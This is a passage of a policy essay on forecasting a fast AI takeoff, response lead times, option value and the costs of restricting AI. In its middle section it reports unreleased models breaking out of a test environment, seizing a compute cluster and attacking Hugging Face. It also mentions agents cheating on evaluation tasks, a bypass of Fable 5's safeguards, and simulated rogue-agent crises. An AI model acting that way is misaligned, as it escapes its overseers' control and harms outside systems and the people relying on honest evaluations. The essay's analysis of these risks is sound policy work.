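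The two camps also underestimated the pace of AI progress in their joint essay. In 2025 they expected that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported. Another internal OpenAI model has since disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in papers dated 4 December 2026 that GeekRadar described. Because both camps made the same mistake, their agreement on a date is less reassuring than it seemed. But mathematicians and proof-checking software can tell whether a proof works, while much of AI research has no such check.

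### What AI can already do in the laboratory

Two experiments from 2026 show how much that difference matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes the first. Agents running on the company's Claude models worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

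*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions without giving them a score to improve. Its "shadow evaluations" used the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for graphics processors, and web access. The papers' original authors then graded what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

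The two papers received overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction, and they finished with more than half of the credits unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software and saw nearly all the same failures.

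The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have also appeared since. The study is still good evidence that leading agents in mid-2026 lacked the judgement that open-ended research requires, and it explains how Anthropic's agents could do so well when someone else had defined success. But it can't show how long that weakness will last. Anthropic reports that its models are getting better at choosing the next step in a research session. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a detour, its best model proposed a better step than the researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, and another Claude model judged the proposals, so the increase is more informative than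 the percentages themselves.

### Whether AI research is already speeding up

The nearest equivalent to the case counts of 2020 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed roughly 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power, and staffing.

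Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's measurements of progress on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

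Epoch AI, the research group whose index Anthropic adapted, had found no recent speed-up in its own benchmarking as of August 2026, according to the Institute for Progress. Epoch's and METR's findings may both be right, because METR had later data, including data on unreleased models, and its largest estimate covers only Anthropic, which may have accelerated while the field as a whole barely did. METR also considered whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

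Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed it. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) stresses these redactions, METR's close ties to the industry, and the timing of the assessment, shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch. He says Anthropic commissioned the work. METR took no payment for it but did accept free use of Anthropic's models.

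Outside evaluators at METR agreed, in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Measurement is also becoming harder just as it matters more, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

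### How fast progress would be after automation

Doubling the pace of research gives two years of progress in one. That is a large change, but it leads to a fast takeoff only if far superhuman AI would have been just a few years away at the old pace. If it was further away, a fast takeoff would require the pace to keep rising.

Faster workers don't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments still need computing power and time to run. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats a true fourfold speedup in labour as very unlikely, and estimates that even a speedup that large would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

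The Institute for Progress points out that full automation might only keep the current trend going, which could happen if each improvement took more effort to find than the last. Data might also run short, or gains in areas with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how likely very fast takeoffs are in mid-2026 after accounting for training time, since a company has to train a model before it benefits from many software improvements. Halstead, however, thinks a takeoff lasting more than five years would be quite unlikely if hardware research and production were automated as well.

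The research literature doesn't settle how likely a fast takeoff is. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) surveyed the field in September and concluded that systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing more, but found no proof yet of reliably accelerating self-improvement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Lorica describes METR's finding more narrowly, as no obvious bottleneck over the next year. A takeoff could easily run into one after that.

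### A range a policymaker can defend

A rough estimate of p is the chance that AI automates AI research by a given date, multiplied by the chance that a fast takeoff follows if it does. The end of 2030 is a reasonable date to use when judging measures that governments are considering now.

A policymaker can defend a probability of about 25 to 80 per cent for automation by then. The low end suits someone who thinks the failures in the shadow evaluations will be hard to fix, and the high end suits someone who largely believes the AI Futures Project but allows for delays that its model leaves out. There is much less evidence about what would follow, and 20 to 50 per cent is a fair range for someone who takes both the measured acceleration and the possible bottlenecks seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust personal judgements like these, but giving the two estimates separately at least shows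 which one people disagree about.

| Chance of automated AI research by the end of 2030 | p if a fast takeoff then has a 20% chance | p if it has a 35% chance | p if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 80% | 16% | 28% | 40% |

The defensible range for the probability of a fast takeoff is therefore roughly 5 to 40 per cent. Kokotajlo would probably go higher, and a firm believer in the normal technology thesis could go lower. But a policymaker who followed either would have to trust one account of AI progress almost completely.

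The cheap hedge has a threshold of about 5 per cent, so it is worth its cost across almost all of this range. The expensive but very effective hedge needs about 29 per cent, which only one of the nine combinations reaches. The expensive and less effective one needs 56 per cent, and all nine combinations fall well below that. These thresholds come from hypothetical costs and benefits, so real hedges will have different ones.

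The case for cheap hedges is also less sensitive to changes in forecasts. A policymaker who is 80 per cent confident of automation by 2030 should reject the more effective of the two expensive hedges if the chance of a fast takeoff, given automation by then, is 30 per cent, and adopt it if the chance is 40 per cent. Nobody yet has good enough evidence to tell which of those figures is closer to the truth.

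## Comparing the time a response needs with the time available

Every protective measure has a lead time, the time between deciding on it and having it work. A policymaker who accepts some chance of a fast takeoff can wait for stronger evidence only if the lead time is no longer than the time between the first evidence that would persuade a government and the harm. If it is longer, the government has to start before it has that evidence.

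If the scenario in *AI 2027* is slowed to the pace of progress its authors measured for 2025, superintelligence arrives about a year and a half after AI automates coding. A legislature that began work when AI automated coding and needed 18 months to pass a law would finish about when superintelligence arrived. Under the normal technology thesis, it would have decades to act.

### How much AI changes while a government acts

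The best-known measure of AI's growing ability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to each agent's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

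If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. With a doubling time of 7 months, it doubles about 2.6 times during an 18-month legislative process, growing about sixfold. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it grows about 35-fold over the same period, because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor.

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and the Institute for Progress still uses that figure. METR's current fit for models released since 2023 is about 129 days, or a little over four months, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At that rate, growth over 18 months would be about 19-fold. The 95 per cent interval for the doubling time runs from 104 to 158 days, so the growth could be from 11-fold to 38-fold.

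| Time the response takes | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 129 days | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 19 times | 35 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | about 360 times | about 1,250 times |

METR's assessment of Anthropic this autumn took 11 weeks. At the current doubling time, the horizon would have grown by half in that time.

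METR's early 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 12 hours, and 19 times that is nearly six working weeks. An AI with that horizon would not be 19 times as dangerous, and nobody knows how to convert hours of software work into expected harm. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether they were done successfully. The human experts have as little background knowledge as a new employee would, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole.

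The measure is also close to its upper limit. METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and at the current pace a model with a 12-hour horizon would have a successor above that limit in under two months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the test contains few very long tasks and that the human times for those are often guesses. Agents also cheat, and Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

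Some laws would remain useful even after 19-fold growth. A duty to report serious incidents is as useful at the end of the 18 months as at the start, but a law that lists the abilities dangerous models had when officials drafted it could be out of date before it takes effect.

### How long responses take

Eighteen months would be quick for a major law. The EU's AI Act took more than three years, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released about halfway through that period, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered.

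New agencies need money before they can hire. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. If Winter and Bullock are right, recruitment would then take years.

The lead time is hardest to estimate for verification technology, which would let one country check that another was keeping an agreement about AI. The Institute for Progress proposes prototypes, hardware testbeds and eventually a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. Much of this is still research, so if a government waited for a crisis before funding it, researchers would have to invent the technology in the limited time left.

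Hardening infrastructure can take longer than passing a law. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) gives the example of DNSSEC, a system that lets computers check that an internet address record is genuine. The White House told federal agencies to adopt it by December 2009. The agencies had guidance and a pilot project, yet nearly 17 years after the deadline, public scans still show federal domains without it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security services and benefit from alarm, but hospitals and water companies would struggle to prepare even if they had several years.

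AI could shorten some lead times, since it can write code and find flaws that need patching. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that AI advisers might help a great deal, but argues that human thinking and institutional schedules would not speed up to match. If the past century's events had happened ten times as fast, in the paper's example, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Some preparations also have to be made before an intelligence explosion. Agreements to share power are one example, because whoever is ahead afterwards would have little reason to sign them.

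### The value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that a society could develop but never restore. If people expect to learn more about the land's value, they have a reason to develop it more slowly, since they can build later but cannot undo what they have built. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Economists call the value of learning more before making an irreversible choice "quasi-option value", and the OECD traces the idea to both 1974 papers.

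Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible in this sense. In the earlier example, a release gains 25 units in a normal world and loses 60 in a fast takeoff. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 20 per cent, releasing the model now has an expected value of 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 60, or 8 units.

Suppose the developer can wait a year, which cuts the gain in a normal world to 20 units, and that by then everyone will know which world they are in. The developer would release the model only in the normal world, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 20, or 16 units. If nobody learned anything during the year, releasing the model at the end of it would be worth only 4 units. The difference of 12 units is the quasi-option value. Waiting is better than releasing immediately if the chance of finding out within the year which world it is exceeds one in three.

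The same reasoning can favour delaying regulation. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) connects the 1974 results to work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who showed that a company can gain by delaying an investment it cannot recover. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible too. A licensing system that is hard to dismantle has such costs.

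Suppose licensing loses 25 units in a normal world and gains 60 in a fast takeoff, which has a 40 per cent chance. Adopting it now is worth 9 units on average. A government that could wait until it was certain would avoid the 25-unit loss in a normal world, but licensing adopted late might do less good in a fast takeoff. If it delivered half the benefit, waiting would be worth 0.4 × 30, or 12 units, so the government should wait. If it delivered a quarter, waiting would be worth 6 units, so the government should act now. The two choices are equally good when late licensing delivers 37.5 per cent of the benefit.

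The lead time largely determines that percentage. A system that takes 18 months to set up provides no benefit if the government becomes certain only a year before the harm. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to act early only if acting late would fail, and in that case irreversible regulation is not a reason to wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In their model, many sectors can adopt a new technology that raises productivity but might do serious damage through misuse. Society learns how great the danger is only over time, and adoption is hard to reverse. The best policy is to adopt gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Faster improvement raises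 the benefits, but it also raises the damage if society adopts the technology too widely before learning of the danger.

In the model, companies adopt AI too quickly when they do not bear all the damage they cause. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the resulting policy as a tax on machine learning plus restrictions in particular sectors.

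The result holds only if learning continues while adoption is slow, but slower adoption would give governments less to learn from the monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The model describes the spread of AI through the economy, where Narayanan and Kapoor already expect caution in the riskiest uses. It is much less useful for judging a danger that arises before any sector has adopted AI.

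### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. It arises because AI's abilities can advance faster than the evidence about its risks. Measures based on weak evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for strong evidence may be too late to reduce the risk.

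The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the state's governor commissioned, leaned towards earlier action. It said in June 2025 that it was uncertain whether the people who warn of extreme risks were right, but that inaction would lead to extremely serious harm if they were. It also argued that evidence should include simulations and adversarial tests as well as harm that has already occurred, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

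*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof is not neutral, because AI companies control much of the evidence and unprecedented harms are hard to study in advance. It recommends that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and disclose risks. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are an example of a company's control over evidence.

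Rules of this kind make waiting more valuable. In the open-release example, waiting was worthwhile only if the chance of learning something was high enough, and disclosure raises that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor support such rules too, so the remaining disagreement is about what else to do before the evidence arrives. Neither the California argument nor the evidence dilemma settles that question, because knowing that inaction could do great harm does not show which measures would work.

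### RAND's simulated crises

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs "Day After AGI" exercises to explore what people would want to have ready if the evidence came as a crisis. Each exercise lasts two hours and brings together 10 to 16 people chosen for their careers and knowledge. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

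All four groups faced the same scenario. In the first half, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and nobody can tell who is responsible. In the second, about a week later, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents spreading through digital infrastructure around the world.

Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they thought it very important to trace an attack quickly. Many thought that current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response to rogue agents that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible. They wished the government already had experts who could rapidly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, critical infrastructure with secure communications and backups, and a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down.

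Rich Girven of RAND reports that by late 2025 it had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. In another of these scenarios, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it has already built it. Over six sessions, participants repeatedly wanted a credible way to check such a technical claim and the ability to act quickly.

The exercises are more useful as evidence about lead times than about the likelihood of such crises, which RAND wrote into the scenarios. Participants who had to respond within a game week kept asking for things that take years to build, and most of what they asked for in the cyberattack scenario was resilience. A two-hour discussion can't show whether a backup system would work, however.

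RAND's researchers think American policy on AGI is more likely to develop in response to crises, and they don't expect governments to prepare mainly by legislating in advance. They therefore recommend contingency plans.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A real test of preparation came this month. On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use (*Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but wanted industry to upgrade quickly. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies have not published their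 methods.

Replacements already existed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for new algorithms in 2016 because a future quantum computer could break much of today's public-key encryption, and it published its first standards in 2024. The new standards rest on different mathematics, and the weaknesses do not affect them. Engineers' preparation for quantum computers therefore also helped against these weaknesses, which emerged first.

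However, they had not finished installing the replacements. When a browser opens a secure connection, it must agree on a secret key with the website and check the site's identity. About 73 per cent of human connections to Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, use post-quantum protection for the key. The certificates that prove identity still use the older cryptography, as GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) explains. Hurst warns that someone who learned to forge the signatures on those certificates could impersonate a server or sign a false software update.

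Organisations have since shown that they can shorten a lead time when they have to. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for completing the change from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI moved theirs from several years away to the first half of 2027. An executive order had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 before the December announcements (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). This gives some support for waiting, since a deadline set before the work is urgent may overstate how long it must take.

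But in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) expects a rushed migration to be far more expensive than a planned one and warns that it could take important systems offline. Some losses are also permanent. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Later upgrades cannot protect messages that have already been copied, and some equipment that agencies buy today may be impossible to secure later.

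An earlier finding shows how quickly AI can discover a weakness. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Claude found the attack in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No working system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its cryptographic algorithms.

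The new standards may also need replacing one day. On 30 November Anthropic published separate results that weaken the mathematics behind two of them. The results do not break either standard in practice, and NIST remains confident in the standards, but Anthropic is somewhat less confident in them over the long run. Otto therefore emphasises "crypto-agility", the ability to change an algorithm again without disrupting everything that depends on it.

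The case supports early preparation, because if NIST had waited until someone broke the old algorithms, organisations would now be looking for new ones. It also supports resilience, because the replacements protect against these weaknesses whether a person or an AI exploits them, and installing the replacements did not require restricting AI development.

Anthropic and OpenAI also limited access to their findings and tightened security around their strongest models, though they acknowledged that laboratories in other countries might make similar discoveries. These restrictions gave defenders more time, which they could use because standards already existed. A fast takeoff could bring dangers for which nobody has a replacement ready.

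### Whether deployment provides the time

Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong reply to this comparison. If risks arise when AI is deployed, a government does not have to act as fast as laboratories invent things. It also has the time companies take to turn a model into a product and customers take to adopt it. A company can deliberately add to that time by delaying wider access. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Defenders can use the delay to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool.

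This works when an attacker has to wait for the release, but not when the danger arises inside the laboratory. According to the Institute for Progress, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July to break out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were also unreleased, so someone who stole one would not have had to wait for its launch.

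Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an escaped model still has to get into other people's computers, and that good defences limit what it can do there. That is right, but the defences must already be in place, because delaying a model's release gives no protection if the model acts before then.

Staged release could also become too slow if AI research accelerated sharply. The Institute for Progress considers a future in which jumps in capability as large as the one Claude Mythos brought in cybersecurity happen weekly or even daily. If they came weekly and defenders needed three months to deal with each, about 13 would be unresolved at any time. A company could hold back its products while defenders caught up, but it would still have the models and might be using them to build the next ones. Requiring companies to report what their unreleased models can do would give governments earlier warning,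 but defences would still take as long to build.

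## Counting the costs of restricting AI too early

A company that keeps a powerful model from attackers for a few months also keeps it from almost everyone else. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, what those people lose is part of C, the cost of the hedge.

Every precaution, such as testing laboratories, audits or backup systems, takes money, skilled staff and political attention that a government could have used elsewhere, and it may bring little benefit if the danger never arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation is mostly about further costs that arise only from limiting who may hold or use powerful AI.

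### The exchange with Derek Thompson

Thompson accepts that new technologies normally go through a chaotic period before safety rules catch up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did. But he thinks AI's dangers may emerge in ways even its developers can't foresee, and that treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep some products off the market. In their answer for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he never says which regulations he means. They therefore give their three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it is precautionary, it burdens people who did not cause the harm, and it bypasses normal government.

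Supporters of resilience-first policy worry about precaution because people may wrongly predict whether a harm will occur and what form it will take. Precaution is also harder to justify when a less restrictive measure, such as better defences, would address the same danger. Limiting what companies may release burdens the developer and every honest user to stop a few criminals. An emergency order skips the procedures that hold officials accountable for restricting people's liberty.

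A few weeks later the American government issued an order with all three marks. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how it came about. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its powerful Mythos model, with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Three days later Amazon told White House officials about a way around the safeguards, and the government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and to comply, the company switched both models off for every customer.

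The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the technique it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an interest in playing down the evidence, and officials may have known more than they disclosed. Without that information, though, customers could not judge whether the restriction was worth their loss of access. Anthropic still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

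The commentary *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* suggests, more hopefully, that a government quick to act on a possible risk is also quick to relent once someone has dealt with it. The Stimson Center expects longer-lasting harm, because countries that saw the United States withdraw access overnight have a reason to choose Chinese models.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show how much effort enforcement can take. Limiting their spread took the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The effort worked to some extent because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

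They see no such bottleneck in AI. Many organisations already share their code, data and training methods, and a state or well-funded company can afford to train a leading model. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. Inspectors could watch the data centres where companies train models, but they would have more places to watch as training gets cheaper. Governments that kept tightening the rules in response might first ban open-weight models, then restrict paid access to closed ones, and eventually control which research people may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or limit researchers' movement between countries.

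Copying a model differs more from enriching uranium than training one does. A state has to enrich more uranium for each new bomb, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them almost for free. But training the most capable models still takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can track more easily than software. The company rules and treaties that Alexander prefers would apply to that kind of training, and he points out in his reply for the AI Futures Project that many attempts at AI safety regulation have exempted open-source projects. Such rules don't require anyone to police home computers, at least until training becomes much cheaper.

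Alexander also doubts that more than a tiny minority of safety groups want to ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone. He may be right about safety groups, but others also want restrictions. Lawfare cites an Axios report in which a source close to the Trump administration said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but companies that sell closed models would gain from such a ban, so Narayanan and Kapoor have some reason to fear that a narrow rule might later be broadened.

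### How far open models trail closed ones

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restriction can gain a few months at most, because open models follow closely behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For open models released during most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

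Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026, based on the newer GLM-5.3, and an average of four months behind in general capability since January. CAISI, the American government's testing body, found GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the real gap is almost twice what the public ones show, which would make the four months nearer eight.

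Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore right that the gap is a matter of months, although it may be more than the few they allow. But these figures apply while Chinese companies freely publish the weights of strong models. An American ban would not stop them, so several months is a fair estimate of the time one country can gain by imposing a restriction. An agreement between the United States and China, which Alexander would prefer, might gain more if both countries kept to it.

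The value of a few months also depends on how fast AI is improving. A six-month delay makes little difference if society has decades to adapt, but it is a third of the time available if AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in 18 months, as in the slowed version of *AI 2027*. The objection that restriction gains only months is therefore most persuasive when progress is slow, which is also when restriction is least needed as a hedge. Even in a fast takeoff, the delay helps only against people outside the leading companies, and only if defenders can make good use of it.

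### Shared weaknesses and lost access

Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about relying on a few models also applies to relying on a single policy. One theft of model weights, or one discovery that makes training much cheaper, could defeat nonproliferation everywhere at once.

The Stimson Center thinks the government is already neglecting its other defences. While Washington tightened control over Mythos, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's 2027 budget. The cut would weaken resilience, but there is no evidence that the restrictions caused it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue, more convincingly, that resilience is neglected because it requires legislators, agencies and many private organisations to work together, which American government has become bad at, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a few companies. This explanation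 is also a problem for their own programme, which depends on the kind of government action they find lacking.

Restrictions can also deprive defenders of useful tools. Uren (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that legitimate security testing looks the same as criminal hacking to anyone who doesn't know the user's intent. Safeguards strict enough to stop criminals will therefore stop some defenders, and Anthropic acknowledges that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. Open models avoid this problem. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the platform used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital cannot change its tactics in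 a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Kapoor and Narayanan think free access has worked before. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they tested. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a short time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

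Outside researchers have a similar interest in access. AISI notes that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, requires a model's weights. But it also explains that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model.

That loss of control is good evidence for Alexander's argument that governments respond more quickly when they deal with a few large institutions. In June the government was able to get Fable 5 withdrawn from everyone on the day it gave the order, which it could not have done with GLM-5.2. But the same central control meant that if the order was a mistake, it harmed every customer.

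Access limits also delay benefits, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reliable way to measure how much people would lose. Badly drawn rules can cause similar delays without restricting access to models. If a law labels all AI in insurance high-risk, for instance, it treats software that reads scanned forms like software that decides claims. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect well-designed rules to speed up adoption. Small drones, for example, spread faster in the United States after the aviation regulator set clear requirements in 2016.

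### Freedom and reasonable disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not restrict freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. This principle is harder to include in a calculation, and in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they admit that they don't know how anyone would quantify the cost of violating it. They think the principle explains much of the opposition to California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but others were scholars and advocates of progress who did not share the bill's unstated premises and thought the government was exceeding its authority.

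Alexander asks whether the harms that concern Narayanan and Kapoor would pass the same test. They want policymakers to take entrenched discrimination and the erosion of social trust seriously, but people disagree about whether AI will strengthen or weaken trust, and nobody has a precise model of that risk either.

He is right that a strict version of the principle would rule out too much, since reasonable people dispute the premises of many ordinary regulations. The principle also doesn't settle whose freedom should come first. A developer who publishes the weights of a dangerous model exposes other people to a risk that nobody can later undo, and may do so based on the equally controversial belief that AI is a normal technology.

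A more defensible version would require governments to give public reasons for a restriction, with stronger reasons the more people it affects. A law that makes a handful of companies disclose their safety tests could meet that standard with modest evidence. A ban on downloading model weights would need much more evidence, and the June order, which came without details, falls well short of the standard.

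### What Project Glasswing bought defenders

Anthropic's staged release of Mythos is a practical test of how much defenders can do with a few months. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing rather than selling it to the public. They used it to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

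Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

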